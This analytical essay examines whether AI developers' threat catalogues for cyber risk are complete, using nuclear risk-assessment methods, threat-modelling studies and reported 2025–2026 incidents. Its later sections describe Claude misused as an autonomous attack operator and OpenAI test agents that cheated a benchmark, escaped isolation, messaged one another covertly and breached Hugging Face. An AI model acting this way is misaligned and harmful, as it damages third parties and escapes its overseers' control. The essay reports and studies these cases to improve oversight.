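Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975, argued that no finite analysis could cover the infinite list of possible accidents. They were worried about scenarios nobody had thought of, which more careful analysis of the known ones could not address. Kaplan and Garrick accept this as a point about risk analysis but not as an argument against building reactors, because any alternative also has unlisted scenarios. Incompleteness alone therefore can't favour one option over another.

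Kaplan and Garrick also propose adding one more category to the list, number *N* + 1, for every scenario not included elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete, but the analyst must then assign a probability to the new category. They point out that there is always some evidence about this probability, because no scenario in the category has happened yet. If one had, analysts would have added it to the list.

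An analyst can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how far a period without unforeseen disasters should lower the estimated rate of such disasters. Suppose that they happen at an unknown but constant rate *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then *e*^(−*rT*), so the longer the quiet period, the less credible a high rate becomes. If the analyst considered every rate equally credible at the start, there is a 95% probability after *T* quiet years that the rate is below about 3/*T*. After 300 quiet years of reactor operation, added up across all reactors, the limit is one disaster per 100 reactor-years. After three quiet years with frontier models, the limit is one disaster a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

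Even that limit may be too optimistic for AI. Kaplan and Garrick combine the records of similar power plants, whereas developers worry about a new model mainly because it can do things earlier models could not. Years without incidents from the weaker models are therefore poor evidence about the new one.

Analysts also need a damage figure for the category, and the theorem gives only a frequency. Developers also cannot test a model for a scenario that nobody has described. The category is still useful because it makes analysts state how much they think they have missed. In the login software example, the missing route added as much harm as the listed route. An analyst who had allowed 10% for everything else would have been badly wrong, but a critic could at least have challenged that figure.

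### What nuclear regulators do about omissions

The Reactor Safety Study used event trees, which follow what might happen after a first failure, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to its possible causes. In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group led by Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that completeness in the mathematical sense was "conceptually impossible". They thought the important question was whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

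This is a more useful standard than perfection because whether a catalogue meets it depends on how important the missing scenarios are, not how many are missing.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the study had met the standard. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. Some members concluded that unknown sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex system well enough to be confident that the combined probability of all known and unknown sequences was much lower than experience already implied.

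Experience in this case meant several hundred reactor-years of operation. Such a record has an advantage over any list of scenarios, because it includes every core melt, whatever the cause. A cyber analyst could similarly count all attacks that cost more than $10 billion, without knowing how the attackers carried them out. But the count would only cover attacks from before attackers had the new model.

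Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, was more confident. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, it judged that the study could not have underestimated the risk by a factor of four or more, and was more likely to have overestimated it. An underestimate by a factor of three would still have been significant by Lewis's standard.

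The reviewers also complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's finding that small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error were important. Six months later, a disturbance, a valve that stuck open and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A more complete list of dangers would not have helped much if the NRC was not acting on those already identified.

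The NRC now has formal guidance on completeness in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the kind of analysis that the Reactor Safety Study pioneered. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines completeness uncertainty as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. It distinguishes omissions that the analyst knows about from those that nobody has recognised.

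A nuclear plant's owner may know, for example, that its risk model leaves out earthquakes or accidents during a shutdown. The owner can either extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which estimates the worst credible outcome and its likelihood to show that even this would have a negligible effect on the result. If the owner does not justify the omission, NRC staff will probably reject the application. They want more justification the closer the estimated risk comes to the NRC's limit.

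A developer could do the same for a scenario it has decided to leave out, such as small ransomware attacks. The bound would need a limit on the number of attacks, because a model that makes attacks easier may also make them more frequent. In the earlier example, 100 groups each attacked five companies a year, and each successful attack cost $2 million. If the model made every attack succeed, the damage would be $1 billion a year, far below the tens of billions that the Frontier Model Forum associates with a catastrophe. If each group could also attack 500 companies a year instead of five, the damage would be $100 billion. The limit might come from the number of companies worth attacking or from how many ransoms a gang can negotiate.

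Frameworks have many known omissions of this kind. Meta leaves some harms to its other safety processes because they unfold gradually, not because it has shown that they are small. Publishing a bounding analysis for each such harm would take little work compared with building a cyber range, and outsiders could check the analysis.

A bounding analysis can't help with omissions nobody has recognised, so for those Drouin and colleagues rely on other measures, such as safety margins, and on monitoring, feedback and corrective action. A reactor's containment building doesn't depend on a complete list of accidents, because it can hold in radioactive material from ones nobody foresaw. Limits on how many requests a customer can make, or checks on who the customer is, could similarly hinder a cyberattack nobody had imagined. Meta includes both among the safeguards it considers for models that reach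 its cyber threshold. They could be just as useful against an unlisted attack involving a model below the threshold, but Meta's framework doesn't require them for such models.

The comparison with reactors is limited because attackers, unlike equipment faults, look for gaps that defenders have missed. When a developer blocks the attack routes on its list, some of the people who would have used them will try others, so unlisted routes will make up a growing share of the remaining risk. A cyber catalogue whose omissions contributed little to risk last year may therefore have significant omissions this year, even if nobody has invented a new technique.

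### How much analysts overlook

Kaplan and Garrick's extra category depends on people being able to judge how much they have missed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees*. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how often each would be the cause. Some participants saw the full diagram, which had six specific branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a version that left out three of the specific branches.

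Those participants should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table compares the share they gave that branch with the share it should have had, based on the answers of people who saw the full diagram.

| Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
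| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

People noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much by a factor of about three. Experienced mechanics also underestimated it. Some of the gap may come from people counting a missing cause under a similar heading, such as treating a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Even so, an analyst's feeling that a tidy list of attacks covers nearly everything is weak evidence that it does. The security experts in SaferAI's ransomware study were in a similar position because they estimated probabilities for stages the researchers had given them.

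Other researchers have measured how many threats analysts miss when they write the list themselves. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students in computer science work in teams to analyse a software system using STRIDE. STRIDE prompts analysts to look for six types of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, denying having performed an action, disclosing information, denying service to users and gaining unauthorised rights. The researchers compared the teams' lists with a reference list they had compiled themselves.

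Precision, the share of the threats on a team's list that were correct, averaged about 81%. Recall, the share of the threats on the reference list that the team found, averaged about 36%. At those rates, a team analysing a system with 50 real threats would find 18 and list about four incorrect ones. Someone who checked the list item by item would be impressed, because most of it would be correct, but would not see the 32 threats the team missed.

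Experienced professionals would probably do better than students, and finding flaws in a software design is a different task from imagining catastrophes. The researchers' reference list may also have been incomplete, which would make the teams' true recall even lower. For frameworks, the distinction between the two measures matters more than the exact percentage, because a developer can have experts review every scenario in its catalogue and still learn little about recall.

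Using more teams should help. If every team independently found 36% of the threats, two teams would together find 59% and five would find 89%. But teams with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. Shared blind spots are also a reason for caution about using language models as threat modellers. A developer can ask a model for 100 lists in an afternoon, but the lists all come from the same training data, so they would tend to miss the same threats.

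### What two overlapping lists can reveal

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first batch included most of the fish in the lake. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

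Suppose one team of threat modellers lists 12 scenarios and another lists 10, with 8 in common. The second team has found 8 of the first team's 12 scenarios, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the scenarios that exist, then its 10 scenarios are two thirds of the total, and the total is 15. In general:

*estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ scenarios in common*

The two teams have found 14 different scenarios between them, so they seem to have missed only one. If they had only 3 in common, the estimate would be 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40, and they would have found 19 different scenarios and missed about 21. With so few in common, the estimate is very uncertain, since one more shared scenario would lower it to 30.

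The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Threat modellers rarely meet either condition. Suppose there are 40 scenarios, 15 from textbooks and 25 obscure. Both teams took the same courses and read the same reports, so they think only of textbook scenarios. If the first team lists 12 of the 15 and the second lists 10, they will have 8 in common on average. The formula then gives a total of 15, which is correct for the textbook scenarios but omits all 25 obscure ones.

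Shared templates have the same effect. If both teams work through MITRE ATT&CK row by row, they will tend to find the attacks that fit its rows and miss those that don't. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same scenario. A judge who counts all ransomware attacks on hospitals as one scenario will find more overlap, which lowers the estimated total, than one who separates attacks through stolen passwords from attacks through the login software.

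The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide up the work, with one covering criminals and the other covering states, their lists will have little in common, and the formula will give a huge number for the missing scenarios. When the people writing the lists have similar backgrounds, though, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

This is why similar lists from different AI companies are weak evidence of completeness. The companies discuss threat modelling in the same industry body and draw on the same public sources, and OpenAI adapted its criteria from Meta's. If they all agree that finding zero-days is dangerous, that is a good reason to test for it, but they may still all have missed other dangers.

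Published catalogues are also a poor basis for the calculation because they have already been filtered. The companies that leave out fraud, for example, have surely heard of it and may have thought it not severe enough or better covered elsewhere. To estimate what threat modellers overlook, a developer would need the lists made before anyone applied the selection criteria. It could ask a team of hackers and a team of bank fraud investigators to list scenarios separately, then compare the lists before showing either team the existing catalogue. A large overlap between these teams would be much better evidence of completeness than a large overlap between two AI companies.

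### Broad scenarios and narrow tests

A developer could avoid missing scenarios by writing very broad ones. "Somebody uses the model to kill many people by attacking computers" covers attacks on hospitals and power grids, as well as many attacks that nobody has thought of. But an evaluator could not tell from it which network to build or what result would count as a pass. A narrow scenario such as "The model gains an administrator's rights on this copy of a hospital network within ten attempts" is easy to test but covers only one stage of one attack.

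Every scenario lies somewhere between these extremes. Kaplan and Garrick note that the entries on a risk analyst's list are categories. "Pipe break", for example, includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Meta's scenario for corporate break-ins similarly covers thousands of possible companies and attack routes. An evaluator can test only a few of them and has to assume that the rest are similar.

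Broad wording therefore replaces a gap in the catalogue with a gap in testing. In the earlier example with twenty serious attack paths, the catalogue contained ten and the tests measured eight. If the developer replaced the ten entries with a single scenario broad enough to include all twenty paths, its scenario coverage would rise from 50% to 100%. Its tests would still measure only eight paths, so test coverage counted by paths would fall from 80% to 40%. A developer that counted by catalogue entries, however, could say that it had tested its only scenario.

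How a list divides dangers can also affect how important each one seems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of the fault tree more important when it was split in two. A catalogue with five kinds of hacking and one kind of fraud may therefore make hacking seem the greater danger, even if it has more entries on hacking only because the writer knew more about it.

Meta's rule that testers must be able to simulate a scenario keeps the catalogue from becoming extremely broad, but it can also exclude a danger because it is hard to test. A developer could instead keep two lists, a broad one of dangers it worries about and a narrower one of those it can test. Readers could then compare the lists to see how many of the developer's concerns its test results address. Meta partly does this with its list of emerging outcomes that need more research.

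### The step from test results to acceptable risk

Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its listed levels. Meta is more careful in its wording and considers a model rated "moderate or lower" safe for broad deployment "without specific mitigations for the threat scenarios and outcomes outlined here". Taken literally, this means only that the model needs no special safeguards against the listed dangers, which accurate tests can support. But dangers that are not on the list still exist when Meta releases the model.

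To conclude that the overall risk is acceptable, a developer needs a further premise. One such premise is that any model able to contribute substantially to severe harm would reach at least one of the listed thresholds, but nobody can prove this, for the reason Lewis and colleagues gave. But it would be enough to make the weaker claim that, although a model below every threshold might still contribute to some severe harms, these harms would add little to the risk.

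An invented example shows why this premise matters more as tests improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could cause a catastrophe by a listed path, and a separate 5% chance that it could cause one by an unlisted path. The tests detect nine out of ten models that are dangerous by a listed path and give no false alarms. If the model passes, the 10% falls to about 1% and the 5% does not change, so the total chance is about 6%, mostly from unlisted paths. Even perfect tests would only reduce the total to 5%.

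The example is unfair to the developers in one respect, because it ignores that a model's abilities are correlated. A model that can't solve simple hacking puzzles is probably also bad at attacks that nobody has described, so a poor result should lower the 5% as well. This is the strongest argument for the inference. It works well for weak models but less well for a model that almost reaches a threshold, because that model is good at many things and may be better at something the developer did not measure.

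Google has a safety margin for models in this position. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. This protects against sudden improvement only in the capabilities Google has listed, because it measures how close a model is to a critical level only for those capabilities.

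Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for a benefit that isn't available more safely. By that standard, a low test score can't make a release acceptable without some account of the release's purpose and the alternatives. Google may weigh the benefits of releasing a model's weights against the risks when the model reaches a level, but its rule for models below every level doesn't call for this comparison.

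### The case for relying on an incomplete catalogue

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that a catalogue is a way to set priorities, since nobody can test for everything. If the listed scenarios account for most of the danger, testing them well will prevent more harm than spending the same effort searching for the last few. The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports this, since the regulator would have gained more from acting on the dangers it knew about than from a longer list.

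Meta can also argue that the outcomes it lists change less than attackers' methods, so a new method may need only a new scenario under an existing outcome. This makes the catalogue easier to maintain, but it does not show that the current scenarios under each outcome are sufficient.

Finally, the developers supplement the catalogue with monitoring. Google tries to learn from monitoring and incidents after release. Meta watches for malicious use across its products and promises to update its published assessment if a model is involved in a major incident. This is close to the NRC's approach to unknown omissions. Monitoring can catch a scenario that nobody predicted if it leaves traces and develops slowly enough for somebody to respond. An unlisted kind of fraud that grows over months would probably meet both conditions.

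Monitoring is much less useful against sudden harm. Meta's criteria give priority to outcomes that are immediate or that nobody can remedy, presumably because a developer must prevent those in advance. If the catalogue omits such an attack, monitoring may not detect it until the damage is done. If the attackers fail first, their attempts might give some warning, as near misses do in the nuclear industry, but only if somebody recognises what they were trying to do.

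The developer of an open model can't see how people use their own copies or withdraw those copies, so it can't correct an omission from its catalogue of threat scenarios after release. It therefore needs stronger evidence that the catalogue is nearly complete.

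## What the attacks and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about the lists

Nuclear engineers could check their lists of possible accidents against the accidents that happened. Cyber analysts have fewer events to check against, but since 2025 AI companies have described several attacks in which a model carried out much of the operation, including some that no human ordered. Comparing these attacks with the lists shows whether developers had anticipated such attacks and whether doing so made any difference.

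### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers left out other accounts banned in the same period because they knew too little about them to classify them.

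They summarized what each user had done, identified the techniques in each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. Claude helped 69% of them develop tools such as malware, and it helped about 65% disguise files or code. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, which is one of the stages where the five amateurs in the hospital example failed.

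The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move across a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A developer that chose its tests by how often attackers ask for each kind of help would therefore neglect the kind most closely associated with high risk. Part of this association may come from the scoring, though, because someone already inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for harm.

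Two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker, the number of techniques used and technical skill, were much less informative. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its score, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score. Each therefore explains less than 8% of the variation in scores between accounts.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may be partly due to Anthropic getting better at catching the dangerous ones.

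Better detection probably explains only part of the rise in the share of higher-risk accounts. The sample contained one higher-risk account for every two lower-risk ones in the first half, and about five for every four in the second. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to a lower-risk one, would have had to grow to about two and a half times its earlier level, which is a large change. But the researchers also needed a detailed record of each account, so a change in record-keeping could have shifted the mix as well.

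These percentages describe only the accounts that Anthropic caught, so they leave out people who split an attack into requests that each looked harmless. The true share of attackers who use AI to move across networks is higher than 6.5% if skilled attackers hide better, and lower if such requests are easier to spot. A change in shares also doesn't show whether the total number of attackers grew.

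### Why every observation fitted the catalogue

All 13,873 observations matched a category in ATT&CK, but this is weak evidence that ATT&CK is complete, because the method almost guaranteed that result. The researchers extracted techniques from the summaries and gave each one an ATT&CK label. They did not record behaviour that didn't resemble a technique, so it could not count as a mismatch.

Suppose two groups attack the hospital company. In the first group, a person reads the result of each step and types the next command. The second group gives a model the hospital's name and leaves it to choose every step unsupervised. The first group can attack only as many hospitals as its members have time for, while the second could attack 200 in one night. An analyst who maps both attacks onto ATT&CK might still record the same dozen techniques for each and conclude that they were the same attack.

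Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK has no entry for a model that runs a whole kill chain, decides in real time what to attack next, or acts without human intervention. They concluded that these behaviours distinguish the most dangerous actors, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add them. They could see the gap because they studied individual cases closely as well as counting techniques.

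To measure such gaps, an analyst would have to describe each attack in ordinary language without looking at the catalogue, then check how much of the description the catalogue covers. Ideally two people would do this separately, since they may disagree about what counts as a match. This method would still miss gaps that appear only in attacks nobody noticed.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The clearest of these cases is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. The attackers got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. They used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study had comparable counts. The median account used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100.

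In this attack, the attackers built scaffolding that let Claude act as the operator, whereas most users in the study had it write tools for them. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. In between, Claude explored the victims' networks, adapted to unexpected systems, and decided what to try next without waiting for instructions.

Anthropic's framework had partly anticipated this. Version 2.2 of its policy, which the Frontier Model Forum still recorded in January 2026, covered models that could automate sophisticated attacks. But the policy focused on destructive attacks and did not list espionage, which usually involves copying information without damaging anything.

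### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked other organisations without being asked to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploitation tasks that Meta also uses. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. It had also isolated the test environment from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped this isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

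The behaviour had started during training in May. Agents (copies of a model that each work on a task with tools) found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. In early July, the agents caused an outage in a shared service. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The response leaders did not know how significant the messages were.

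By 8 July, the agents had set up a new message board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and, over the following days, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It later added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

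The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's test set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this. A Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

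OpenAI identified several causes in the models' behaviour. The models cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI also blamed its own safeguards, because it already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs but had not done so in these tests.

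OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic for the next incident, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. In another retrospective test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure was more than 100 times lower when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The models' behavior in ChatGPT may therefore have given little warning of how they would behave in the laboratory.

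Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the weeks in which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. These breaches, too, happened during evaluations, and Anthropic announced them only after OpenAI's disclosure, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes. OpenAI's review also found a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard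 companies look for them.

### The events compared with the lists

The table compares these events with the developers' frameworks. It marks an actor or path as "listed" if the framework covers it in general terms, and the scale as "listed" only if the actual harm reached the level the framework is meant to prevent. These are judgements about wording, and another reader might decide some differently.

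| Event | Framework | Actor | Path | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Listed under another risk | Listed | Not listed |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Listed under loss of control | Listed under loss of control | Not listed |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published afterwards | Listed under misalignment | Listed under misalignment | Not listed |

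OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included models that find unknown flaws or carry out whole operations, and the Hugging Face agents did both. The actor was harder to place in that framework, which treated long-range autonomy as a subject for research and, The Decoder reported, put the bypassing of safety mechanisms in the same group. OpenAI (2026) published its other framework on 28 May, less than two months before the incident. Its loss-of-control category includes a model that evades its developer's controls.

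The last row is the least certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate threat model for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and it discusses sandboxing, or isolation, during training and tests. But Anthropic published the report after the incidents, so the row cannot show what the company had listed before them. One of the claims in the report's argument has the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". Google and Meta also need this premise, which may be false, but they do not state it.

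None of these events was an "unknown unknown". OpenAI had written in 2025 that a model able to carry out long attacks by itself might get past the safeguards confining it. Its existing list was enough to foresee the Hugging Face incident, but the company needed to act on that danger during its own tests.

The frameworks' scope helps explain why it did not. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released and only in some cases to internal ones. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Developers write most threat scenarios to help them make release decisions, but this harm came before any such decision was needed.

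Meta had considered this possibility, warning in its April 2026 framework that loss of control may be about as likely with internal use as with any other deployment. But Meta still treats escape from containment as an emerging threat, so its current scenarios would not have covered a breakout like the one at OpenAI.

OpenAI's levels for loss of control would also have been a poor guide. OpenAI describes most of the three tiers as exploratory. To reach the second, a model must be able to reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its reasoning. The agents in July often wrote down exactly what they were doing, and OpenAI's monitors easily flagged this when the company ran them afterwards. The agents went unnoticed for so long because nobody was running those monitors, so a test of their ability to deceive might have given a reassuring result.

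Safety experts also accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly worked by themselves for days, which seems to meet that condition. If the critics are right, OpenAI failed to apply safeguards its framework already required, and adding scenarios to the catalogue would not have corrected that.

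### Autonomous cyberattacks in California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 names this danger more directly than OpenAI does. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways a model can do this include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and evading the control of its developer or user.

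The loss-of-control row in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the same four crimes and the evasion of control, but not cyberattacks. OpenAI has a separate row for cyber offence, but it describes the risk as "enabling" attacks, mainly by helping malicious people. Neither row therefore covers an attack that a model carries out on its own initiative.

The gap may be small in practice. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control, and one that copies private data may have committed something like theft. OpenAI also states that the framework covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them. The omission matters more for a model that stays within the access its user gave it but disables another organisation's systems, because it may not have stolen anything or evaded anyone's control. An evaluator who builds tests from OpenAI's rows could easily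 miss this case.

The two texts also differ in which victims count. An attack that seriously injures 60 hospital patients but kills none meets the law's figure. OpenAI mentions only deaths, although it presents its figure as an example of the severe harms its text covers.

### How much the events can show

Every entry in the table's last column is "not listed", which is mostly what the developers intended. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for harms such as thousands of deaths, and the theft of some private data from an AI company is far less severe. A framework for catastrophes can be complete and still leave out many smaller incidents, so the comparison cannot show that a developer missed a catastrophe.

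Although the incident did little harm, it shows that models can take this path. The damage was limited partly because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. If they had looked for those answers on a hospital's network, the same persistence could have disrupted patient care. But the hospital's systems might have resisted them, or its staff might have stopped them sooner, so the incident doesn't show how far models would get against another target.

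Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. A threat modeller at OpenAI in early 2026 might have had 50 worrying possibilities to consider, each described in a sentence or two in some document. After July, the sentence about models escaping their confinement looks like a clear warning, and the other 49 possibilities are easy to forget. The table has the same problem, because anyone who knows how an attack went can usually find a broad phrase that covers it. Developers could make a fairer test possible by publishing dated scenarios with a probability for each. Outsiders could later see which dangers the developers had taken seriously.

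None of the listed catastrophes has happened, but this is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because a few years can pass without one even when the yearly risk is high. It doesn't show that the safeguards worked either, since models may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe for most of that time.

The few known incidents can't be used to estimate what share of the serious paths a catalogue covers. A catalogue that covers three out of three incidents may still miss serious paths, just as 13,873 matching observations did not make ATT&CK complete. Companies also discover the attacks that their monitors and investigators are prepared to recognise, so the events they miss may be the ones least like anything in the catalogue.

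### What developers changed afterwards

Meta and Google revised their frameworks in April 2026, three months before the July incident, so the revisions could not have been responses to it. Meta's revision did add loss of control as a risk domain.

Anthropic's clearest response to misuse was to change its safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that, partly because of their findings, the company expanded its systems for spotting high-risk techniques and began developing ways to detect attacks that a model carries out over many steps. It now automatically blocks some requests to its most capable models, such as requests for ransomware. Anthropic also rewrote its policy three months after it disclosed GTG-1002, but the reason it gave was that its capability thresholds were ambiguous.

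The policy changes listed in Anthropic's August Risk Report concern AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and the governance, coverage and redaction of risk reports. None of the headings mentions cyberattacks. In September, the company introduced a system that monitors business customers for misuse without retaining their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).

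On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it would delay a frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). According to Anthropic's statement in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it made the decision independently of any security incidents, which would include those of the summer.

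OpenAI announced the most direct change to a framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company needs a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and will revise that framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no new framework between 7 October and 9 November.

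OpenAI changed its practices sooner. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all tests that involve tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so it has some incentive to cut back later.

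By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and it trained its frontier models without live internet access. These measures apply at the stage where the Hugging Face incident began. They also depend less on the catalogue than capability thresholds do, because cutting a model off from the internet can stop an attack that nobody thought to list, if the isolation holds this time.

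## Who checks the list besides the developer

The developers wrote the threat catalogues described so far, and they mostly decide for themselves whether those catalogues are good enough. Outsiders examine some of this work, but "external review" can refer to very different jobs. For the hospital scenario, a reviewer might ask any of these questions:

- Did the developer follow its own framework, for example by running the network test it promised before release?
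- Were the tests sound, or did poor elicitation make the model look weaker than it is?
- Do the safeguards work, or can the five amateurs talk the model out of refusing?
- Is the list adequate, or does it leave out a serious path such as the flaw in the doctors' login software?

A developer could keep every promise, test well and build strong safeguards, and still have the wrong list of threat scenarios. We therefore can't learn much from a favourable review until we know what the reviewer was asked to check.

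### Who decides inside the companies

Meta's framework gives most of the authority to two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. They assign each model its risk level and decide whether to deploy it. They also confirm each new version of the framework, so they make the final decision on which scenarios it contains. An internal governance team checks compliance, and the board of directors oversees the whole process. Meta is developing a protocol that will let employees report violations anonymously, but the reports will go to the same two executives as well as the governance team.

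OpenAI involves more people in revising its Frontier Governance Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, several department heads and the executives can all propose changes. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs. OpenAI presents material changes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes its reasons within 30 days. It makes sense for lawyers to manage a document that has to satisfy several laws, but they are better able to notice a missing legal requirement than an attack scenario missing from the list.

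Meta and OpenAI consult outside experts when they choose to. Meta invites them to its threat modelling workshops "where relevant", and there they can question whether the list is adequate. OpenAI says it "may solicit" their views on risks and safeguards. But neither framework requires the company to publish what the experts suggested or to explain why it turned a suggestion down, so if Meta rejected a scenario that an expert proposed at a workshop, the public would probably never know.

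Google's framework of February 2025 gave the approval of its response plans to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

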